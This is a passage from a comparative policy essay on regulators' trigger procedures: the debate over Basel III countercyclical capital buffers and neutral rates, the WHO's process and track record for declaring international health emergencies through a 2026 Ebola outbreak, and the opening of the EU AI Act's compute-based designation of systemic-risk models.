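The trend attracts the most technical criticism. Although the one-sided filter uses only the data available at the time, its estimate for the latest quarter is unreliable because the next few years may show that an apparent boom was part of the trend. *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time* (Edge and Meisenzahl, 2011) compared early and later estimates for the United States and found revisions as large as the gap itself. These came mainly from changes in the estimated trend, and much less from corrections to the credit and GDP figures. *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter* (James Hamilton, 2018) argues that the filter produces patterns that have no basis in the data.

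A long boom also distorts the trend for years afterwards. The British trend rose from 110% of GDP in early 1999 to almost 150% in mid-2009 because the filter gradually incorporated the boom into it. Credit then had to exceed that inflated level before the gap could turn positive again, so a new boom that started lower could grow for a long time without producing a signal.

Repullo and Saurina (2011), in *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer of Basel III*, objected to dividing credit by GDP. They found that the credit-to-GDP gap tends to move in the opposite direction to economic growth, so a mechanical rule would raise capital requirements in weak years and lower them in strong ones. They preferred plain credit growth as an indicator. The British figures for 2009 illustrate their point.

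Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), two BIS economists, answered several of these criticisms in *The Credit-to-GDP Gap and Countercyclical Capital Buffers*. They pointed out that the buffer exists to protect banks from financial cycles, which are much longer than business cycles, so its correlation with growth in ordinary years matters little. The correlation also comes largely from periods after a crisis, when officials should already have used their judgement to release the buffer. They argued that later revisions to the gap are irrelevant because a policymaker needs to know whether the gap as first calculated predicts crises.

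Drehmann and Yetman (2018) gave Hamilton a similar reply in *Why You Should Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter – At Least to Generate Credit Gaps*. They accepted his criticisms in principle but treated the choice of measure as an empirical matter. They compared the Hodrick-Prescott gap with alternatives, including Hamilton's, in 41 economies from 1970 to 2017, and no alternative beat it as an early warning of crises.

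The defenders have the stronger argument on whether the gap predicts banking crises, since an indicator with a crude trend can still be the best available and the critics did not find a clearly better one. But banking crises are rare and often hit several countries at once, so evidence from 41 economies is weaker than it would be if their crises were independent. Drehmann had also co-written the BIS study on which the committee based its formula. Predicting credit crises does not help with a pandemic, and the defenders largely accept that the gap is useless for timing a release of the buffer. They defend it as a guide under human supervision, and the committee had never proposed anything stronger.

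### A buffer for ordinary times

Since the pandemic, many authorities have stopped waiting for the credit-to-GDP gap to widen before requiring a buffer. They set a "positive neutral" rate, which applies even when officials judge risks to be neither high nor low. According to the Basel Committee, at least 17 jurisdictions had such a framework or were introducing one by November 2024.

| Neutral rate | Jurisdictions |
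|---|---|
| 2% | Netherlands, Poland, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| 1.5% | Ireland |
| 1% | Australia, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Estonia, Hong Kong, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia, South Africa, Spain |
| 0.5% | Greece |

Britain adopted the idea first, in 2016, and most of the others followed after 2020. The neutral rate remains optional under the Basel standards, but the Basel Committee (2024) said it "supports and sees benefits in" authorities' ability to set one.

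Its main attraction is that it does not depend on a warning. Under the original design, credit grows, statisticians publish the data, officials agree that the growth is excessive and announce an increase, and banks then get up to a year to comply. This takes well over a year even if nobody hesitates. Britain's credit boom before 2007 lasted long enough for this process, but the pandemic gave almost no warning. When a danger can arrive faster than the requirement can take effect, the protection has to be in place beforehand, and a better indicator won't solve the problem.

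A neutral rate also means that officials' mistakes do less harm. If they fail to recognise a boom, banks still hold a buffer of 1% or 2% that can be released. If they do recognise it, they can raise the rate further. In some countries the neutral rate adds to the buffer that banks would hold at the peak of a boom. In others banks just build part of that buffer earlier, so they hold capital for longer but the maximum is the same.

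The drawback is that banks must hold the capital every year, including the many years without a crisis. Authorities have tried to limit the burden by phasing the requirement in while banks are profitable, usually over more than a year. Some have also reduced other requirements. The Dutch central bank cut a buffer that its three largest banks had held permanently and later introduced a 2% neutral rate for all banks. It expected the exchange to leave the three banks' total requirements broadly unchanged while making more of their capital releasable. When Britain doubled its neutral rate from 1% to 2%, a decision it announced in 2019, it lowered other requirements so that banks' total capacity to absorb losses stayed about the same.

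Choosing the neutral rate takes as much judgement as reading the gap. The Dutch central bank started from its banks' largest accumulated losses in the last crisis, €12 billion between 2007 and 2016, and also wanted a rate large enough to release in stages. The European Central Bank is developing two methods. One uses data from 318 banks to estimate losses that existing requirements probably don't cover, and gives 1% to 1.5% depending on how severe a loss the buffer should absorb. The other simulates recessions at different levels of risk and gives about 1.3%. Greece chose 0.5% and Poland 2%, and no formula shows that either is wrong. But even a neutral rate set half a point too low gives regulators some buffer to release in a crisis, which they wouldn't have if they relied on a gap that stayed below 2 points until then.

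Officials also have to decide when times are ordinary. Spain's central bank sorts conditions into low, standard and high risk with the help of 16 main indicators on the economy, credit, financial markets and banks. It still uses the credit-to-GDP gap, adapted to Spain, but only as a supplementary indicator. Most authorities mix indicators with judgement, and some don't publish all the indicators they use. This makes it harder for outsiders to predict a decision or recognise a bad one than it would be with a single international formula.

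Hong Kong shows how far the buffer can drift from its original purpose. It cut its rate from 1% to 0.5% in October 2024, below its neutral rate, so that banks could better support the economy. The 2010 guidance warned against using the buffer to manage the business cycle, and a buffer released to help a weak economy is not available for a financial crisis. Banks may well have been under enough strain to justify the cut, but a neutral rate makes it easier to use the buffer this way because there is always something to release.

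### Britain's 2% and the case against it

The Bank of England has used a neutral rate for longer than anyone else. It cut the rate to zero in March 2020, announced 1% in December 2021 and 2% in July 2022, and has kept it at 2% since that rate took effect in July 2023. Its reasons show that the decision now depends little on the gap. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2025), global risks were elevated in December 2025 but the debts of British households and companies remained low. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports that the committee kept the rate at 2% because banks had enough capital and good assets, even though global risks had increased. The law firm A&O Shearman (2026) reported the same rate in July, when the committee called it the "neutral setting".

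In September the committee judged that linked financial shocks had become more likely but kept the buffer at 2%, as Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) reported. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, describes a higher risk that several vulnerabilities "crystallise simultaneously", partly because the financing of AI investment has become complex and opaque. That day the Bank announced that it was keeping the rate at 2% to give banks room to absorb unexpected shocks, according to Yicai's *英国央行：将逆周期缓冲资本率维持在2%不变* (2026).

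This is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of "neutral". If 2% is right when risks are neither high nor low, a growing danger should eventually bring a higher rate. The committee's best defence is that the new dangers come mostly from abroad and from financial markets, while British borrowers are not heavily indebted. It may also think that banks can already withstand such shocks, which its stress tests are meant to check. Yet having 2% in reserve could make officials less willing to take the unpopular decision to ask for more. By November 2024, no authority had ever set a rate above 2.5%.

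A bank that objects to the rate has few formal options. The Basel guidance provides no hearing or appeal, unlike the US process for designating a nonbank. Leaving these out is easier to justify for a rate that covers all lending in a country than for a decision about one company, because the authority makes no finding about any particular bank. In Britain, a bank could seek judicial review, as with most decisions by public bodies, but it would have to show that the committee acted unlawfully or irrationally, which is difficult because the committee has wide discretion. In the United States, the Federal Reserve has said it expects to seek public comment before changing the rate.

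A bank could have a stronger argument in some countries, where the law allows a positive rate only when credit is growing excessively and systemic risk is building up. A neutral rate applies when neither is happening, so the bank could argue that the authority has exceeded its powers. Hong Kong removed this problem in 2023 by amending its legislation so that excessive credit growth is no longer a precondition. A legislature that makes one indicator a strict legal condition may later prevent officials from acting on dangers that the indicator misses.

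Banks have more influence over the framework than over individual decisions. The Dutch central bank consulted them before publishing its approach in 2022, and governments can take up their concerns. On October 28, 2026, the British finance minister wrote to ask the governor of the Bank of England for further changes to capital requirements. The letter, HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), singled out overlapping requirements on domestic lending and stressed that British rules should be internationally competitive.

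Four weeks later the Financial Policy Committee completed its review of bank capital. Regulators will consider lowering minimum requirements for domestic lending to offset the 2% buffer, as Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) reported. The changes would reduce large banks' requirements for Tier 1 capital, the highest-quality kind, by about half a percentage point in normal times. The letter did not cause the proposal, since the review had already begun, but the government and the committee were moving in the same direction. The committee also warned that cutting requirements "much further would risk financial instability", according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026).

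Financial News' *PRA proposes power to cut O-SII bank buffer rates to zero* (2026) describes a plan by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the bank supervisor within the Bank of England, to make the buffers of banks that matter to the domestic financial system releasable too. The authority could cut these buffers to zero in a systemic shock and rebuild them over several years, with 12 months' notice before each stage.

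## How the WHO declares an international health emergency

The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) decides whether an outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). A committee of experts gives advice, but the advice is not binding, and there is no formula for the decision. An epidemic can double in size within days, so this procedure is much faster than the Bank of England's process for raising the countercyclical buffer, which normally gives banks a year's notice.

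The procedure comes from a treaty, the International Health Regulations (IHR). Countries adopted it in 2005, two years after the SARS epidemic, and it now has 197 parties. Its purpose is to control the international spread of disease without unnecessary interference with travel and trade. Pielke, in *WHO Declarations of Public Health Emergencies Need to Better Use Expert Advice*, notes that governments had expressed the same two goals almost a century and a half earlier. The goals can conflict, because a country that promptly reports an outbreak helps other countries but may lose tourists and export customers.

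### Which outbreaks countries must report

Each country assesses outbreaks on its territory using the decision instrument, a flowchart in Annex 2 of the IHR. If the flowchart leads to notification, the country must tell the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment.

| Event | What the country must do |
|---|---|
| Smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, a new subtype of human influenza, SARS | Notify the WHO of even a single case |
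| Cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever, haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, and other diseases of special regional concern | Answer four questions |
| Any other event of potential international concern, including one with an unknown cause | Answer the same four questions |

The questions are whether the event has a serious impact on public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it carries a significant risk of international spread, and whether it carries a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. Two "yes" answers require a notification. (Some proposed escalation criteria for AI borrow the list of diseases that countries must always report.)

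Requiring only two "yes" answers out of four makes the test sensitive. Suppose officials answer "yes" to each question 80% of the time for a dangerous outbreak and 20% of the time for a harmless one, and that their answers are independent. They would report 97% of the dangerous outbreaks and 18% of the harmless ones. If the rule required four "yes" answers, they would report only 41% of the dangerous outbreaks and almost none of the harmless ones. In practice, the answers are not independent, because the same officials base all four on the same data, so the test probably misses more than 3% of dangerous outbreaks. The low threshold still makes sense because a notification mainly starts a confidential exchange with the WHO, and a false alarm at this stage does little harm.

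The questions leave a lot of room for interpretation, especially for a government that would rather not report. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) examined the instrument's sensitivity (how reliably it identifies the events that matter) and specificity (how reliably it excludes the rest). It concluded that more prescriptive criteria and training for reporting officials could improve the results.

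The WHO can also follow up reports from other sources, such as doctors or the press. It must ask the country concerned to verify them, which has 24 hours to give an initial reply. If the country refuses the WHO's help and the risk is large enough, the WHO should share what it knows with other countries. Otherwise it generally keeps a country's reports confidential until there is a specific reason to release them, such as confirmed international spread or the declaration of an emergency.

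### How the Director-General decides

The IHR define a PHEIC as an "extraordinary event" that creates a public health risk to other countries through the international spread of disease and that may require a coordinated international response. An event must meet all three parts of the definition. None of them sets a numerical threshold, such as a minimum number of cases or affected countries.

Article 12 requires the Director-General to consider information from the affected country, the Annex 2 instrument, the committee's advice, scientific principles and evidence, and the risks of international spread, interference with international traffic and harm to human health. These factors are unweighted, like the ten in the US law on nonbank designation.

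A Director-General who thinks an emergency is occurring first consults the affected country. If the country agrees, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee which recommendations to issue. If the Director-General and the country cannot agree within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether there is an emergency. The country can therefore delay a declaration slightly but cannot veto it.

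The Director-General chooses the committee's members for each event, mostly from a standing roster of experts. The members should include at least one expert nominated by the affected country. That country may present its views to the committee but may not delay the meeting to do so. After the meeting, the committee reports its views, the Director-General makes the final decision, and the WHO publishes both.

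One person, the Director-General, therefore picks the advisers, sets their agenda and decides whether to follow their advice. This makes it clear who is responsible, and it prevents a minority from blocking a decision, as can happen on the US council. But much depends on the Director-General's willingness to offend governments, which elect the Director-General and pay for much of the WHO's work.

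After declaring an emergency, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, for example to trace contacts or screen departing travellers. Countries do not have to follow them. The recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them, for up to three months at a time. The emergency itself lasts until the Director-General ends it, but the committee usually meets again every few months to review the evidence because the recommendations need renewing.

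A declaration is thus mostly a warning. Drawing on her experience as a committee member, Jee (2020) writes in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* that its purposes include prompting countries with weak health systems to prepare and giving the WHO a framework for supporting them.

### The higher level added in 2025

Amendments that took effect in September 2025 created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". This is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that spreads widely to and within several countries, exceeds what their health systems can handle, causes substantial social or economic disruption, and requires rapid international action involving whole governments and societies. A high risk of the first three conditions is enough, so the Director-General can declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals fill up.

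The Director-General decides on this level through the same procedure. *To tier or not to tier* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) argues that the level's importance has been underestimated. When Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus called COVID-19 a pandemic in March 2020, the word had no legal meaning under the IHR. The amendments made such a declaration a formal power.

The new level adds little by itself. The recommendations remain voluntary, and the WHO's new duty to remove barriers to medicines and vaccines applies to every PHEIC. The level would have more effect under the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's member states, adopted the agreement in 2025. Zhang and Guo expect that, once it is in force, a pandemic emergency would activate its provisions on research, technology transfer, the sharing of pathogens and the distribution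 of supplies.

### The declarations so far

The table covers the declarations from the first one in 2009 to the one in May 2026.

| Emergency | Declared | Reported at the time | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | April 25, 2009 | A few dozen confirmed cases | August 2010 |
| Polio | May 5, 2014 | Exports of the virus from 3 of 10 infected countries that year | Continuing |
| Ebola, West Africa | August 8, 2014 | About 1,700 cases, 930 deaths | March 2016 |
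| Zika | February 1, 2016 | Clusters of birth defects in Brazil | November 2016 |
| Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) | July 17, 2019 | About 2,500 cases, 1,700 deaths | June 2020 |
| COVID-19 | January 30, 2020 | About 7,800 cases, 170 deaths | May 2023 |
| Mpox | July 23, 2022 | Over 16,000 cases, 5 deaths | May 2023 |
| Mpox | August 14, 2024 | Over 15,600 cases and 537 deaths that year in the DRC | September 2025 |
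| Ebola, DRC and Uganda | May 17, 2026 | 10 confirmed and 246 suspected cases | Continuing |

The number of cases does not determine whether the WHO declares an emergency, nor should it, since a few cases of a new influenza can be more alarming than thousands of cases of a familiar disease. But the three Ebola emergencies involve closely related viruses, and the Director-General declared the latest one with about a tenth as many reported cases as in 2019.

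### Two late declarations for Ebola

When the WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014, the country had reported 49 cases. The virus reached Liberia within days. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, did not convene an Emergency Committee until August 6, by which time the disease had killed more than 900 people in four countries. The committee agreed unanimously at that first meeting that the outbreak was an emergency, so the delay of more than four months came from the decision not to convene the committee sooner. More than 28,000 people eventually caught the disease, and more than 11,000 died.

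*Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies*, a paper on the lessons of this epidemic, also blames the criteria. It points out that the IHR give less weight to a country's need for outside help than to, for instance, the current number of cases, and argues that this need should become a primary condition for a declaration. The proposal is sensible, since 50 cases are far more dangerous where a few patients can overwhelm the nearest hospital. But it requires a government to admit that it cannot cope, or the WHO to conclude this over the government's objections.

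In the eastern DRC, where an outbreak began in August 2018, the WHO did call a committee early. It met in October 2018 (just over 200 reported cases), April 2019 (about 1,200) and June 2019 (about 2,100). Each time it advised against a declaration, and Tedros followed the advice. At its fourth meeting, on July 17, the committee advised a declaration, three days after the WHO reported a case in Goma, a city of well over a million people on the border with Rwanda.

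The June decision is the hardest to defend. Infected travellers had just carried the virus into Uganda, and the committee accepted that the outbreak was extraordinary and could spread internationally. It still advised against a declaration because it thought formal recommendations would not improve the response. Its acting chair said a declaration might do more harm than good. Neighbouring countries might have closed their borders, which would have hurt the Congolese economy and made it harder to bring in staff and supplies.

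Under the definition, however, the test is whether an event may require a coordinated response, not whether declaring an emergency would help. The committee had in effect added a cost-benefit test, as the US council did openly in its 2019 guidance. Article 12 gives some support for this, because it requires the Director-General to assess the risk of interference with international traffic. But whether a disease threatens a country and whether declaring an emergency would be useful are separate questions, and a committee that merges them gives no clear answer to either.

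### COVID-19 and the lost week

The 15 members of the COVID-19 committee first met on January 22 and 23, 2020, when there were 557 confirmed cases, almost all of them in China. The members were about evenly split on whether to recommend a declaration. Villarreal (2022) recounts that they asked the Chinese authorities for more data instead. When they met again on January 30, China had more than 7,700 confirmed cases and the virus had reached 18 other countries. They advised a declaration, and Tedros made it the same day.

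Confirmed cases had multiplied almost fourteenfold in eight days, though some of the increase came from wider testing. When a disease is spreading this fast, waiting a week for better data allows many more infections. Yet many governments did little even after the declaration, so an earlier one probably would not have changed much.

*Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19* (Lundgren, Klamberg and colleagues, 2020) covers 180 countries, 101 of which declared a national state of emergency by mid-June 2020. Very few did so in the weeks after January 30. Nearly all did so between early March and early April, around the time Tedros called COVID-19 a pandemic on March 11. Zhang and Guo cite a similar finding from 2021 by a WHO review committee, that most countries substantially stepped up their response only after the word "pandemic" appeared.

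The timing alone can't show that the pandemic label was effective, although Zhang and Guo conclude that it was. By March 11, Italian hospitals were overflowing and the virus was spreading in dozens of countries, so governments had much stronger reasons to act than in January. Lundgren and colleagues caution that the WHO's statement may not have caused the states of emergency that followed it, and they find signs that governments copied their neighbours. A state of emergency is also a rough measure of a response, because some countries could act under their ordinary laws. The evidence does show that a PHEIC, by itself, moved few governments to take drastic measures.

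### Acting without the committee's agreement

Mpox, a disease related to smallpox, began spreading in 2022 in many countries that had rarely seen it. In June, the committee advised against declaring an emergency. When it met again on July 21, nine members opposed a declaration and six supported one. Opponents pointed out that the disease was rarely fatal and largely confined to men who have sex with men, and that a declaration might stigmatise these men. Supporters stressed that mpox was spreading in new ways that scientists did not yet understand. Tedros declared an emergency two days later, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's support.

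The IHR clearly allowed this, since the committee only advises. It is less clear whether the mpox declaration did much good. Cases fell from August onwards, but vaccination and changes in behaviour were already under way in the worst-affected countries. Zhang and Guo note that the declaration did not lead to equitable access to vaccines.

In May 2026 Tedros went further and declared an emergency before convening the committee. Health Policy Watch reported that no Director-General had done this before. On May 15, according to the WHO, laboratory tests in the DRC confirmed Bundibugyo virus, a rare cause of Ebola disease, in eight samples, and Uganda confirmed an imported case. Tedros made the declaration two days later.

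WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives the reasons under each part of the definition. Two people with no apparent connection had fallen ill in Kampala, Uganda's capital, after travelling from the DRC, so the disease had already crossed a border. Eight of the first 13 Congolese samples, which came from several areas, were positive, and clusters of unexplained deaths were appearing across the province of Ituri. This suggested that the outbreak was much larger than the official count. There was no approved vaccine or treatment for this virus, and armed conflict made parts of the region hard to reach. Tedros treated the uncertainty about the number of cases as part of the danger, whereas the committee in January 2020 had treated uncertainty as a reason to wait for more data.

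The legal basis was the paragraph of Article 12 that covers cases in which the affected countries agree with the Director-General. That paragraph mentions the committee only in connection with recommendations. Another paragraph, however, lists the committee's advice among the things the Director-General "shall consider" when determining whether there is an emergency. It is still reasonable to read the treaty as letting the Director-General declare an emergency without that advice when the affected countries agree, since it would otherwise have little need for separate procedures for agreement and disagreement. This route would not have been available if an affected government had denied having a problem.

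The question soon lost its practical importance. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that the committee met on May 19 and agreed with Tedros. By the time the formal recommendations followed on May 22, the WHO had already published similar guidance as ordinary "advice". Declaring the emergency before the committee met gained only a few days, but it had little downside.

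The early declaration did not contain the outbreak. By August 22 the DRC had 5,514 confirmed cases and 2,642 deaths. It was already the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record by confirmed cases, according to *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) from ESCMID, a European society of infection specialists. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by November 17. A week later there were more than 12,000 confirmed cases and 5,900 deaths, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026).

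Nobody knows how many people would have died if the declaration had come later. Uganda stopped its own transmission, with 20 confirmed cases, and Kenya and Nigeria, which the virus reached later, had no new cases in the two weeks before the November update. In the DRC, a declaration could do little about insecurity, which remained the greatest obstacle, or about deaths outside treatment centres, which made up almost two thirds of all deaths in the three weeks before November 17.

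Although the declaration came soon after the laboratory result, the virus had probably been spreading for weeks, since 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths were already on record. The WHO notes in one of its recommendations that GeneXpert, a widely used rapid testing system, cannot detect Bundibugyo virus, which may help explain why nobody identified it sooner. The procedure can't start until someone has recognised the event, however quickly the Director-General acts afterwards.

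### How consistently the committees apply the criteria

Researchers have compared the committees' published statements with the treaty's definition. Mullen and colleagues (2020), cited by Villarreal, analysed 66 statements and found that committees often interpreted the criteria vaguely and inconsistently, and often did not explain which ones an event had met. Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein (2025), in *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, examined 101 statements from before and after the start of the pandemic. They still saw a need for a standardised interpretation of the criteria and for the committees to recommit to clear, transparent communication.

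The WHO has treated international spread inconsistently. Ebola cases in Uganda were not enough for a declaration in June 2019, but two cases there were an important reason for one in May 2026. Committees met ten times about MERS, a coronavirus that spread from the Middle East to South Korea and caused 186 cases there in 2015, but never recommended a declaration.

Some of this inconsistency may come from how the statements are written. They are short summaries of long meetings, and a committee can have good reasons that it doesn't publish. Different diseases also deserve different treatment. For example, an experimental vaccine was available in 2019 but not in 2026. Still, outsiders can judge only the published reasons. In the MetLife case, a US court held the financial council to its published guidance, but no court can ask an Emergency Committee why it treated two similar outbreaks differently.

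A numerical threshold would not solve this, because a sensible number for measles would be absurd for smallpox, and nobody can set one in advance for an unknown virus. Publishing guidance on what makes an event "extraordinary", and requiring an explanation of each part of the definition in every decision, looks more workable. Tedros's statement of May 2026 comes close to this model, and its reasoning is much easier to challenge than that in the committees' earlier summaries.

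Some of the criticism concerns who decides as well as how. *From PHEIC to PHECs* describes scrutiny of the committees' composition and deliberations. It presents a separate continental emergency, which the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention can declare, as a way for African countries to set their own priorities. The agency declared one for mpox on August 13, 2024, one day before the WHO declared its own, and kept it in place when the WHO ended the global emergency in September 2025. A second authority can make up for the first one's delay, but governments and donors may then get different answers about whether a disease is an emergency.

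### What governments do when they disagree

A country that objects to a declaration can argue its case during the consultation and before the committee, and can later propose that the Director-General end the emergency. It has no right of appeal. A country and the WHO can take a dispute over what the IHR mean to the World Health Assembly, but the Assembly normally meets once a year, and the declaration stays in force until then. Airlines, exporters and others who lose money have no formal role.

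This would be hard to accept if a declaration imposed legal duties as heavy as those on a designated US financial company. But the WHO's recommendations are voluntary, so governments that disagree can ignore them, and governments often do more than the WHO advises. On January 30, 2020, the COVID-19 committee did not recommend any restrictions on travel or trade. The next day, the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China.

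Article 43 of the IHR lets countries take additional measures if these rest on scientific evidence and restrict travel no more than the reasonable alternatives would. A country whose measure significantly disrupts international traffic must report it and the reasons for it to the WHO within 48 hours, and review it within three months. The WHO can ask the country to reconsider, but there is no penalty for refusing.

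The lack of enforcement weakens the whole system, because a country that reports an outbreak may face travel bans. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported the omicron variant of Covid-19, and within days many countries had stopped flights from southern Africa. This gives the next government in that position a reason to delay reporting. In May 2026 the WHO advised that no country should close its borders, partly because closures push travellers towards unmonitored crossings, but it could not make governments comply.

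Countries can also reject changes to the treaty itself. The latest amendments were due to take effect 12 months after the official notification of September 19, 2024, and countries had ten months to reject them or enter a reservation (WHO, 2024). A country that did nothing accepted them. Eleven countries, including the United States, Germany, Brazil and Canada, rejected them. Seven of the eleven said they needed parliamentary approval first and would withdraw the rejection once they had it, while Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States appear to have had political objections. If the Director-General declares a pandemic emergency, the effect on countries that have not accepted the concept is therefore uncertain.

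### The complaint about a single alarm

For most of the IHR's history, the WHO could either declare a PHEIC or not, with no intermediate level of alert. In January 2020 this was awkward for committee members who thought the COVID-19 outbreak was serious but did not yet meet the definition. The committee and Tedros complained afterwards that the system was too restrictive. Critics proposed a traffic-light scale, or a regional alert for outbreaks that threaten only part of the world.

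Governments negotiating the amendments considered a lower level, which drafts called an "intermediate alert" and then an "early action alert". It would have come with non-binding advice for events below the PHEIC threshold. Governments dropped it and kept only the higher level. The amendments therefore do not address the original complaint, because they help distinguish very serious emergencies from serious ones but not worrying outbreaks from minor ones.

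Zhang and Guo think governments were right to drop the lower alert level. They think it would add little, because the WHO already publishes outbreak news and shares warnings with governments through a restricted website. They also doubt that it would raise money, since even full emergency declarations have done so only with difficulty. Regional alerts might also weaken the idea that countries everywhere should help each other.

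The best argument for an amber light is that it would let a divided committee warn the world without settling its disagreement. This could also do harm, because an evenly split committee, like the one in January 2020, would probably have chosen amber and might then have waited longer to choose red. Whether the earlier warning would have been worth the delay depends on how governments respond to amber, and their weak reaction to red in February 2020 gives little reason to expect a strong response.

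The WHO has found a way to grade its response under a single level of alarm. Its recommendations of May 2026 grouped countries by risk ("very high" for the DRC, "high" for Uganda and the region, and "low" for the rest of the world) and gave each group its own measures. The DRC was to trace and monitor contacts for 21 days and screen departing travellers, its neighbours were to prepare laboratories and response teams, and distant countries mainly had to be ready for a sick traveller. This gives countries much of the detail that a traffic-light system would provide, but only after a declaration, so it does not help while the committee is still hesitating.

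### How emergencies end, and why polio's has not

An emergency ends when the Director-General decides, after consulting the affected countries and the committee, that the event no longer meets the definition. The disease does not have to disappear. COVID-19 was still killing people every week when Tedros ended that emergency in May 2023, but it was no longer an extraordinary event. After an emergency ends, the Director-General can still issue temporary recommendations to prevent a recurrence, or "standing recommendations" for a longer-term risk, as Tedros did for COVID-19 in August 2023.

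The Ebola emergency of 2026 has so far remained in place through two reviews. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that the committee met on August 18, that Tedros agreed with it that the epidemic was still a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency, and that he issued new recommendations on August 24. The committee considered the epidemic's rapid growth in the DRC to be "of grave concern", according to the WHO. Tedros kept the emergency in place after a third meeting on November 17 and issued updated recommendations on November 25. Each set of recommendations came a day or two after the previous one would have expired, unless he had extended it in the meantime. Such a gap hardly matters for voluntary advice, but it would matter for binding obligations on a company.

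Polio has been an emergency since May 5, 2014. By then health workers had eliminated the wild virus from most of the world, but it was spreading again from countries such as Pakistan, Syria and Cameroon. The committee reviews the situation about every three months. After its 45th meeting, in May 2026, the Director-General again extended the recommendations, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency status*.

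The polio emergency has continued mainly because the goal is eradication. For most diseases, an emergency could reasonably end once cases fell to a low and stable number. With polio, a single exported infection can undo years of work in a country whose vaccination rates have slipped, so the committee can always point to a remaining risk of international spread. The recommendations are also useful in practice because they ask infected countries to ensure that travellers are vaccinated before they leave. Ending the emergency might look like a loss of interest just when the last cases are the hardest to prevent.

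The long polio emergency fits the treaty badly, since it is difficult to call an event extraordinary after 12 years. The IHR also provide that temporary recommendations may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly after the emergency is determined. For the May 2014 determination, that would have been the Assembly of May 2015. The extensions comply with this rule only if each new finding that the emergency continues counts as a fresh determination, which would leave the limit with very little effect. Standing recommendations could preserve the vaccination advice without the emergency. The committee has acknowledged concerns about the emergency's length and discussed this alternative, but it has preferred to keep the emergency in place.

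## The EU's designation of AI models with systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, combines an indicator, the amount of computation used to train a model, with official designation. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training computation exceeds a fixed threshold, and the developer has to argue otherwise. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate individual models below the threshold. A developer that breaks the EU's rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, whereas the WHO's emergency declarations lead only to advice.

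### Two routes into the class

These rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and was trained using more than 10²³ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps.

The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the official text as of July 27, 2026, sets out two ways a general-purpose AI model can enter the systemic-risk class. The first is to have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Benchmarks and other technical tools can establish this, and the law presumes it once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The second is a Commission decision that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, made on the Commission's own initiative or after a "qualified alert"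 from the scientific panel of independent experts.

The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII when making such a decision. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists them: the model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), training data, training compute, kinds of input and output, test results and abilities, reach in the EU market, and number of registered users. The Act presumes a large reach once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Like the ten factors in the US law on nonbank companies, these criteria are unweighted, and no combination of them obliges the Commission to act.

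### One model above the threshold and one below

Larkspur and Teasel are two invented models, the first with 200 billion parameters and the second with 20 billion. Both were trained on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so Larkspur needed 6 × 200 billion × 15 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and Teasel needed a tenth of that.

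Larkspur is above the threshold, so under the European Commission's *Article 52*, its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of knowing that the model will meet it. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* points out, so the deadline will often fall before training ends. If Larkspur's developer settles its plans on March 2 for a run that finishes in August, the notification is due by March 16. Officials then have months to prepare before the risk exists, whereas none of the financial regimes gives them that time.

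With its notification, the developer may argue that Larkspur's specific characteristics make it an exception. It might show that the training was inefficient and that Larkspur performs far worse than the leading models. If the arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated", the Commission must reject them. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not suspend the classification in the meantime. A slow decision therefore hurts the developer, whereas in the US process it left the company free of obligations.

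Teasel's developer does not have to notify the Commission. But if a better training method had made Teasel almost as capable as the leading models, and 30,000 European businesses used it, the scientific panel could raise an alert and the Commission could designate it. Keeping a model's training just under 10²⁵ operations therefore does not guarantee that it stays out of the systemic-risk class.

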